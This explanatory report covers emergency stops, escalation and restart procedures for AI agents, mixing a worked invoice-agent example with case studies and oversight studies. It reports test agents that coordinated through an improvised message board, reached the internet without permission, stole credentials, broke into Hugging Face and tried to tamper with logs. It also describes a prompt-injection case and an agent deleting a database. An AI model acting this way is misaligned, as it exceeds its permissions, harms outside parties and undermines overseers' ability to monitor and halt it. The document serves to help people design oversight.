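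A company can have monitoring tools and on-call staff and still lack most of the answers an escalation procedure should give. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began shutting down its hacking tests 22 days after the first alert about them. In the meantime, agents from the tests broke into Hugging Face.

### The missed warnings at OpenAI

The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents had turned a shared software store into a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report that OpenAI published with it, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

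| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
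| 5 July | The shared store had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline and revoked credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It shut the intruder out, told the police and disclosed the attack without knowing the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
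| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts at 12:03 UTC | OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tom's Hardware summarises. The break-in began on 11 July, and nobody connected it with OpenAI until nine days later.

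IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds gaps in both monitoring and governance. The main gap in monitoring was that OpenAI had programs to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct but did not run them on these tests. Monitoring did work on 27 June, when the tool raised an alarm. The responders found the right test, and even the message board, but let the test continue. Eight days later, the leaders of the response did not know the message board existed, although colleagues had by then found it twice.

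The conversation on 17 July was another missed chance. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim of the attack, when it was the source. The companies found the connection on 20 July, the day they compared evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that address on 17 July, OpenAI might have saved three days by asking whether the attack was coming from its own systems. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems.

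All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the attack on Hugging Face also began on a weekend. Weekend staffing may not have affected OpenAI's decisions, but Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### What lawmakers asked

Twenty-nine members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions on 10 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident and what that would have required. They also asked which protocols determine when staff must escalate such a case to leadership, and whether staff had followed them.

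OpenAI replied that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It also said it would monitor its systems' actions more closely and had made the internet harder to reach during safety tests. It did not supply the logs the lawmakers had requested.

Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a letter of 2 September, objecting that OpenAI let the tests continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. He added that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could not examine the message boards in May or the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July. OpenAI had also not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident.

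The criticism that OpenAI continued the tests is fair for June. In July, OpenAI paused them and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but it resumed them before the leaders of the response understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Its own timeline shows that it could have halted the incident by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The question about protocols remains partly open because OpenAI has published plans for a new protocol but is still reviewing how staff handled the early signals.

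### Recommending a stop and ordering one

The team that saw the message board in May had information but no clear way to act on it. Workers at oil refineries have had the same problem. American federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". A worker who notices the danger has only the right to refuse work that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure them.

After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California changed this for its refineries. Perez explains that refinery employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. This lets anyone argue for a shutdown but leaves the decision to someone who knows how to shut the unit down safely.

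Pausing the invoice agent is much safer than shutting down a refinery, so the invented company can let any payment clerk do it alone. The Californian division between recommending a shutdown and ordering one suits the company's more disruptive options. For example, any employee could recommend that the bank suspend the company's access, but only the finance director could order it, because the suspension would also stop wage payments.

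A right to recommend a shutdown achieves little if nobody has to answer the recommendation. In August 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage of a London Underground train with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but nobody told them it had been received, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Accident investigators found that fear had spread because passengers perceived "little or no response" and could see no staff.

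In 2023 about 100 passengers left a train at Clapham Common in similar circumstances. The investigators thought the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park may have been an underlying factor.

A clerk who reports wrong payments and hears nothing might shut down the whole payment service. The procedure should therefore require an immediate reply that names the person handling the report and gives a deadline for their decision. An automatic receipt helps, but it doesn't show that a person is dealing with the problem.

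### Time limits and the meaning of silence

When a train stopped on a Victorian railway line, its guard walked back along the track and clipped small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail. The wheels of a following train set them off, and its driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, a driver who had received this warning had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal, although silence had no meaning without a prior warning.

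The same default suits the invoice agent because people notice a needless pause sooner than a fault. If nobody answers an alert and the agent is paused, staff will probably notice within an hour that no payments are leaving, by which time the pause has cost €6,000. If a faulty agent keeps running until someone reads the evening log, the loss may reach €480,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds 6,000/480,000, or 1.25%, rather than the usual 10%. Even a complaint that is only ten times as likely in a faulty hour as in a sound one would justify a pause, because it raises the chance of a fault to about 2%.

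If stopping an AI system would be dangerous, the procedure should not stop it just because no one has responded. When someone pulls the alarm on a modern British train between stations, the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

The time limit determines how much the company can lose while it waits. If a faulty agent runs at full speed, the company can lose up to €15,000 after the alert with a default pause at 15 minutes, and up to €30,000 with one at 30 minutes. The company could also throttle the agent to 60 payments an hour, or pause it, until somebody answers.

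| Until somebody answers, the agent is | Misdirected in 15 minutes if faulty | Misdirected in 30 minutes if faulty | Cost of delayed payments in 15 minutes | Average total for 15 minutes after a monitor's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running at full speed | €15,000 | €30,000 | None | €2,300 |
| Throttled | €1,500 | €3,000 | €1,350 | €1,600 |
| Paused | None | None | €1,500 | €1,500 |

The averages use the 15% chance of a fault that follows an alarm from the company's monitor. If the agent is faulty, throttling it first saves €13,500 over 15 minutes and €27,000 over 30, but pausing it at once is slightly cheaper on average. After a weak report with a 2% chance of a fault, 15 minutes at full speed cost €300 on average, compared with about €1,400 for throttling. With these figures, throttling is never the cheapest choice. The company should pause the agent if the chance of a fault is above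 the 10% threshold, and otherwise leave it running at full speed while someone checks.

Throttling becomes attractive if the agent can send the most urgent payments first. If this ordering avoided half the cost of a full pause, throttling after a monitor's alarm would cost about €1,000 for 15 minutes, a third less than pausing. Throttling is also useful if the person on duty is allowed to slow the agent but not to pause it.

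The ten-minute hold on payments reduces the maximum losses further. If the alert comes just as the fault begins, and the pause also blocks orders already waiting, the company loses at most €5,000 with a 15-minute limit and €20,000 with a 30-minute one. Neither limit recovers money lost before the alert, which matters when the first sign of the fault is a complaint from an unpaid supplier.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

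After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its monitors examine models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts now page security and research staff at any hour. Responders may end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

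On 27 June, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a test may continue after an alert only if the on-call staff can show that the alert is false.

Under the rule, responders would have had to pause the tests by 12:33 on 19 July if the alert had been marked severe and had paged them at once. Instead, they began stopping the tests five hours later. By then, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, and created an administrator account.

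However, a responder can pause "the relevant activity" only after identifying it. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual account activity, and OpenAI connected it to the hacking tests only later. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the model's family was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found and shut down another version. The company is developing tools to find and halt tests by type of work, agent or evaluation. Until those tools are reliable, the procedure should name something broader to pause when the source is unknown, such as every test that uses the affected service.

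Thirty minutes can also be too long. On 11 July the agents obtained credentials from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC and shared them on the message board 26 minutes later. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI tuned that monitoring to this kind of behaviour while studying the incident, so a different kind of failure might set off an alert much later, or not at all.

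The rule helps responders who are unsure more than those who are confident but wrong. The responders in June knew where the scanning came from and still thought a stop was unnecessary. Someone equally confident today might call a similar alert false because it came from a known test. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that require escalation should help, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a list, responders only have to decide whether the behaviour occurred, without judging whether it is serious.

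### Automatic and human stops

OpenAI's rule doesn't specify what happens if nobody answers the page. The company is working on a system that would end a test if the paged staff don't respond within a short time. Its longer-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that the process still depends on people.

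Speed is the main argument for an automatic stop. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so no time limit for a human decision would have saved it. An automatic stop also doesn't depend on a responder who may be tired at the weekend or used to seeing strange behaviour in hacking tests.

False alarms are the main argument against an automatic stop. A hacking test looks like an attack, so a sensitive stop might keep halting legitimate tests until staff raised its threshold or exempted the tests. Agents may also tamper with the evidence, as Greenblatt (2026) reports they tried to do with logs in the July incident, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An automatic stop that relied on a log the agents could edit might never trigger, although a person reading the same log could also be fooled.

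Process plants combine the two. An operator responds to the alarm first. If a measurement then crosses a set limit, an automatic system shuts the process down, even if the operator is absent, slow or wrong. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also triggers the shutdown, on the same principle as the railway's rule about silence.

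How much to automate depends on what the stop would destroy. Automatically pausing the invoice agent does little damage and is easy to reverse. OpenAI loses some computing time and unfinished results when it ends a test, so automatic termination may be acceptable there too. A person should usually decide whether to delete an agent's files or cut off a service that others rely on. A person also needs to telephone another company to ask what it has seen.

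### A procedure for the invoice agent

In the invented company's procedure, an alarm from the monitor immediately blocks the agent's payments. A report from an employee or supplier, which may be weaker evidence, starts a 15-minute timer while the agent keeps running.

| Time since the alert | Who is responsible | What they may do alone | If they do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | Payments clerk on duty | Pause the agent, or close a supplier's complaint after checking the payment | The payment service pages the duty engineer |
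| 5 to 15 minutes | Duty engineer | Also revoke the agent's access to the payment queue and email | The payment service pauses the agent, if it is still running, and pages the finance director |
| 15 to 30 minutes | Finance director | Also ask the bank to suspend the company's access | The pause continues, and the service pages a named deputy |

The clerk is responsible for the first five minutes, but the engineer and the director may pause the agent at any time. None of them may lift a pause alone. The clock stops only when someone pauses the agent or records a reason for continuing. Acknowledging a page isn't enough, because the responder could then get distracted, as the control-room operator at La Porte did.

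Some cases should go straight to the director, even if the clerk or engineer has answered:

- The agent is still making payments after a block.
- The fault has harmed someone outside the company.
- Nobody can identify the source of the problem within 15 minutes.
- The alert resembles an earlier one that somebody dismissed.

The last condition would have applied at OpenAI on 5 July if the responders could see what their colleagues had found on 27 June.

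The contact list should give a named person and an out-of-hours number at the bank, the cloud operator and the model provider. Each of them should have the company's number too, because the bank may notice the misdirected payments first. If another organisation reports an attack or strange payments, staff should check whether the company's own agent could be responsible by comparing details such as account numbers, server addresses and times.

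The company should also choose its investigation tools in advance. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

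Staff should keep the record where the agent cannot read or change it. For each alert, they should write down when it arrived, who saw it, what evidence they checked, what they decided and when the bank's record confirmed any halt. They should explain a decision to let the agent continue as fully as a decision to stop it, and whoever handles the next alert should have to read that explanation first.

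## Reaching a safe state and deciding when to restart

When the payment service blocks the invoice agent, some payments are half finished, suppliers are still waiting, and money that went to the wrong accounts is still missing. The people who halted the agent now have to reach a safe state, and doing so carelessly can cause more damage than the original fault.

### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

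On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer set the hand brakes on five locomotives and two cars, then shut down every locomotive except the first. That locomotive's compressor kept the air brakes pressurized.

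The rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and the engineer had to test that they did. But the engineer left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the train stayed still and the test appeared to succeed. Only seven hand brakes were set, and without the air brakes the train needed at least 17, and possibly 26.

Soon after the engineer left, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. They discussed the train with a traffic controller and with a railway employee who had no background in operating locomotives, and then everyone left. With no engine running, air leaked out of the brakes. The cars also had automatic brakes that respond to falling pressure, but the pressure fell too slowly to set them off. Shortly before 1 am the train rolled away. It reached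 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Shutting down the burning engine was reasonable, but nobody at the scene realised that the train was staying still only because that engine was running. A safe state should not depend on anything continuing to run. Canadian and American regulators responded with stricter rules for securing parked trains. Perez cites a Canadian order that prohibited leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track when coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

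The block on the invoice agent could fail in a similar way. If the payment service keeps the block only in its working memory, restarting the service would remove it and release the waiting orders. A test of the block could also mislead the engineer, as the brake test did. If the engineer has already withdrawn the agent's access to the queue, no new orders go out, whether or not the block works. The engineer therefore has to test each measure with the other one off.

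### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which the robot maker Universal Robots summarizes in *Stop Categories*. According to the equipment maker Schneider Electric, an immediate stop removes power from the machine's actuators, the parts that produce movement. The equivalent for an AI agent is to cut off its access to tools.

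| Category | In a machine | In an AI agent | Main danger for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power at once | Revoke access to tools at once | Leaves actions half finished |
| 1 | Stop under control, then remove power | Let the current action finish and record it, then revoke access | Allows a little more harm |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause the program and leave its access in place | The agent may resume by mistake |

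Escalators in Washington had a gradual stop as well as an emergency button. According to Perez, staff used this "glide stop" outside emergencies to bring an escalator gently to a halt within 60 inches.

For the invoice agent, a controlled stop (category 1) is usually better. Letting one more payment finish risks an average loss of €100 (5% of €2,000). Cutting the agent off between sending a payment and recording it could lead a clerk to pay the full €2,000 again. If the agent were deleting a database, the next action could do the most damage, so the engineer should cut its access immediately.

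wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's guide, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2, which it reserves for changes of operating mode. The same caution makes sense for software, since a paused agent that still has its passwords is one mistaken command away from acting again. The payment service should therefore enforce any pause by rejecting the agent's orders.

### Shutting down in sequence

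A chemical plant needs a controlled stop because cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore follow a written order of steps to reach a defined safe state, a procedure Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. In a reactor that produces heat, for example, they might stop the feed first but keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down.

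Under American workplace law, a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger cannot bar the people needed to shut it down in "a safe and orderly manner".

An AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and somebody has to deal with each of them. A sensible order is:

1. Block new actions.
2. Settle or cancel actions in progress.
3. Preserve the logs, the agent's memory and instructions, and a record of which model it was using.
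4. Hand the work over to people or a simpler system.
5. Reverse what can be reversed.
6. Confirm the halt at every halting point.

Blocking comes first because the fault would otherwise keep costing money during the other steps. Staff preserve the evidence before reversing anything because reversals change the records that investigators need. If two people are available, one can copy the logs while the other settles payments.

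*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents in use, warns that saving an agent's state takes more storage and processing as the text the agent is working from grows. This matters if the company saves the state before every payment, but a single copy after a halt should be manageable. The copy may also contain the fault, such as an instruction planted by an attacker, so staff should keep it for the investigation and restart the repaired agent from a clean state.

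The last step extends the overseer's check of the bank's record right after the block. At the invented company, the engineer also looks for calls to the model, outgoing emails, scheduled jobs and any second copy of the agent, like the model version OpenAI at first overlooked.

### Half-completed payments

Suppose the fault began 30 minutes before the block. The agent has created 300 orders, 15 of them misdirected. The ten-minute hold has kept back 100 orders, five of them misdirected. The other 200 have left the queue, including ten misdirected ones worth €20,000. If the bank takes 30 seconds to confirm a payment, it has not yet confirmed about five of the 200.

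| State of the payment | What staff do |
|---|---|
| The agent has prepared it but not queued it | Discard it and return the invoice to the unpaid pile |
| It is waiting in the queue | Check the account against the original invoice, then release or cancel it |
| The bank has it but has not confirmed it | Mark it "unknown" and ask the bank before paying again |
| The bank has paid it but the ledger does not show it | Enter it in the ledger before anyone pays by hand |
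| The bank has paid it and the ledger shows it | Check the account and try to recover the money if it is wrong |

If a clerk assumes that the five unconfirmed payments failed and sends them again, the company could pay another €10,000. Restarting the agent can cause the same error. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, warns that a restart may repeat completed actions or revive permissions that the agent had used up. For example, the finance director's approval of one large payment might then authorise a second. The payment service can prevent most duplicates by rejecting a second payment for the same invoice, whether the agent or a clerk sends it.

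### Reversing the agent's actions

A common way to undo a long computer process is to pair each step with a compensation, another step that reverses its effect. Cancelling a flight, for instance, compensates for booking it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system built on this principle. The system logs each action as pending before the agent takes it and as completed afterwards. If an action fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for the completed actions in reverse order, because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

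In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Ordinary agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover, while RAC succeeded in two. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but the results are a good reason not to leave the clean-up to the agent.

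A reversal can also get out of control. Perera and colleagues adapted SagaLLM, a rival system that uses a language model to plan its recovery. When they removed its usual limits in another test, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping.

RAC itself would handle the invoice agent's payments badly. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects, but nobody can recall these bank payments. The company can only ask the recipients to return the money, or pursue them for it. RAC also reverses everything, although 285 of the agent's 300 orders were correct.

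*Always-On Agents* proposes linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If a company later discovers a wrong account number in its supplier database, it can identify exactly which payments used that number. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any way to roll back an agent's actions. Even with good records, reversal gets harder when several agents work on the same data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

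### Keeping dependent services going

Halting a system also halts whatever depends on it, and restarting the system may not restore those services immediately. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. People halt the agent, but the plants take days to recover and the country has no backup supply. The dependence is realistic, since a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

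For companies, the more likely problem is losing a model that many routine processes use. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a model's sudden withdrawal could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends listing which important processes use AI, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems they connect to. Both work for companies that sell security products, but the advice takes little effort to follow, and a company without such a list may not discover a dependency until something stops working.

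A backup has to be independent of the fault. If the invoice agent is paying the wrong accounts because the supplier database is corrupt, an older payment program that reads the same database will pay them too, but a clerk working from the original invoices will not. The block must also leave staff able to help the people already affected, so clerks at the invented company must still be able to pay a supplier whose money went to the wrong account. The emergency-stop standard from the standards body ISO (1996) similarly required that a machine's emergency stop not impair the means of releasing trapped people.

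Clerks may no longer be able to make every payment by hand. If each payment takes a clerk three minutes, replacing the agent takes 30 clerks. With only three, the company can make 60 payments an hour, so it should first pay the suppliers who would suffer most from a delay. The clerks also need access to the bank and must remember the procedure. If the company removed their access when it introduced the agent, they can't make any payments until somebody restores it.

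### Conditions for restarting

In the ISO standard, resetting an emergency stop only makes a restart possible, and restarting the machine is a separate step. Likewise, lifting the block on payments should not restart the agent. Before the agent restarts, people should find the cause and repair it, someone other than the repairer should validate the repair, and there should be a plan to return the service in stages.

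The American workplace regulator, OSHA, gives similar advice for industrial robots. If a safeguard proves ineffective, work should stop immediately. The employer should then revise the risk assessment, have it validated again and retrain the workers before work resumes.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA, the American aviation regulator, ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure if certain problems appeared. It also told Boeing to address the flight software, but the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 on board. Regulators worldwide then grounded the aircraft.

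According to the FAA's review (2020), a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A software function called MCAS responded by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. When the pilots countered it with a switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. Repeated commands could move the tail so far that the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

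Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and stay inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control. Boeing first focused on when MCAS should activate and reset, but the FAA widened the review. The wider review found an extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required the pilots to act promptly, and Boeing added a monitor to stop wrong commands from the flight computers.

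The FAA also required that safe flight after a foreseeable failure of this system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a special procedure. The 2018 interim order had relied on pilots to carry one out quickly. A company that kept a faulty invoice agent running and told its clerks to watch for wrong account numbers would be taking the same risk.

Validation was stricter than when the aircraft was first approved. During the first approval, the FAA delegated part of the work to Boeing, and according to a report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020), schedule, cost and production pressures at Boeing compromised safety. This time the FAA itself decided whether each change to MCAS met the rules. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the repairs were also reviewed by a board of experts from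 NASA, the Air Force, a transport research centre and the FAA, none of whom had taken part in the original approval.

The European regulator, EASA, carried out its own extended review, published as the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). But the reviewers were not fully independent of Boeing or of one another, because the national authorities all examined the same Boeing data. The FAA did about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. If Boeing's data had left something out, several reviewers could have missed it.

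The return took 20 months from the grounding:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the aircraft |
| November 2019 | First tests of how the new software handles failures |
| December 2019 | Airline crews test the workload in a simulator |
| June to July 2020 | First software audit and certification flights |
| August to September 2020 | Final failure tests and software audit; pilots from several countries try the new training |
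| 17 November 2020 | The FAA approves the design |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts the grounding order and lists the work required on each aircraft |

After the order was lifted, airlines still had to modify each aircraft, test its sensors and put their pilots through new training before resuming flights. The FAA inspected each aircraft built during the grounding and reviewed every US airline's training programme. American Airlines planned to resume flights in late December 2020, and United and Southwest in early 2021.

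Perez notes that the grounding order set no date for the fleet's return and did not require the accident investigations to finish first. The Ethiopian investigation was still open when flights resumed. Regulators needed to understand the technical fault well enough to remove the danger, but not to have a complete account of the accident. Perez finds no equivalent sequence in AI law, although Anthropic's withdrawn models also returned in stages.

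### Restarting the invoice agent

If the engineer finds that a database move swapped some suppliers' bank details, the database needs correcting, and a clerk can check the entries against the original invoices. If the model occasionally invents account numbers, there may be no single error to correct, so the payment service could instead reject any account that doesn't match one the supplier has confirmed, just as Boeing's monitor stops wrong commands from the flight computers. The company should test this check with invented account numbers, because a week without errors might only mean that the model hadn't invented any.

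Before the restart, staff must mark every invoice that the clerks have paid by hand, or the agent will pay it again. The agent then processes old invoices without sending any money, and a clerk compares its choices with the correct accounts. Once the required reviewers have approved the restart, the agent makes 60 real payments in an hour, and a clerk checks each one before it goes out. If the fault still affected 5% of payments, there would be only a 5% chance that all 60 were correct. The delays cost about €5,400.

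Sixty payments are too few to reliably reveal a smaller fault. If the repair had only reduced the error rate to 0.5%, there would still be a 74% chance that all 60 were correct. To have a 95% chance of catching such a fault, clerks would have to check about 600 payments. Two clerks could do this in five hours, but the delays would cost about €24,000 whether or not a fault remained. If the agent instead returned to full speed while one clerk checked 60 payments an hour at random, the smaller fault, if it existed, would cost about €20,000 on average before the clerk found it. The company should therefore go straight to full speed with random checks, unless it has good reason to expect a remaining fault.

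The company will be tempted to rush because of the backlog. If 600 invoices arrive each hour and three clerks together pay 60 an hour during an eight-hour halt, 4,320 invoices will be waiting when the agent restarts. If the agent can make 720 payments an hour and new invoices keep arriving at the same rate, it will need 36 hours to catch up. Raising its speed limit or shortening the ten-minute hold would clear the backlog sooner, but would weaken the company's protection when the repair is least proven.

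## Preparing and testing the people who must intervene

After the invoice agent restarts, the company relies on a clerk's random checks to reveal any remaining fault. Those checks work as planned only if the clerk recognises every wrong account number, and experiments give reason to doubt that the clerk will.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused the commands a coding agent wanted to run. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, although refusing took only a click. If a clerk caught wrong payments at that rate, a fault affecting 0.5% of payments would cost about €147,000 instead of €20,000.

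### Trusting the system over the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

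Training does not remove the bias. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

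People who miss an error often feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in two of the tasks the agent's code had a defect that those checks did not catch. They fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

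The company would therefore learn little by asking the clerk "Are you sure?" The time the clerk spends may be a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the difference is the time the repair took.

Perez also notes the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people override a system that is right. A clerk who was once embarrassed by a wrong payment might halt the invoice agent over every unusual invoice, at a cost of €100 a minute.

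### Fading attention and lost skill

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that their attention faded. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, but this doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a study environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Still, the gap is very large, and the human check added almost nothing to the automatic one. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

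A visible failure makes people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure, they fixed 1 of 11. Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a company should not expect one frightening incident to keep its clerks alert for months.

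Overseers can also lose the skill they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents has the same effect. Some of their evidence comes from personal accounts and early studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

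There is better evidence that skill in the underlying task matters. In the programming study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The invented company should therefore choose overseers who know its suppliers and payments well, even if they know little about AI.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. For example, a clerk could spend an hour each week paying 20 invoices by hand, at three minutes each, which would also show whether the clerk's access to the bank still works.

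### Showing overseers the right information

An overseer can't always detect an error from the request they are asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

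Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one display and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
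| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it may also have helped, but the estimated effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

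A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent gives of its work. The 12 people who tested the new design found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than with the old design.

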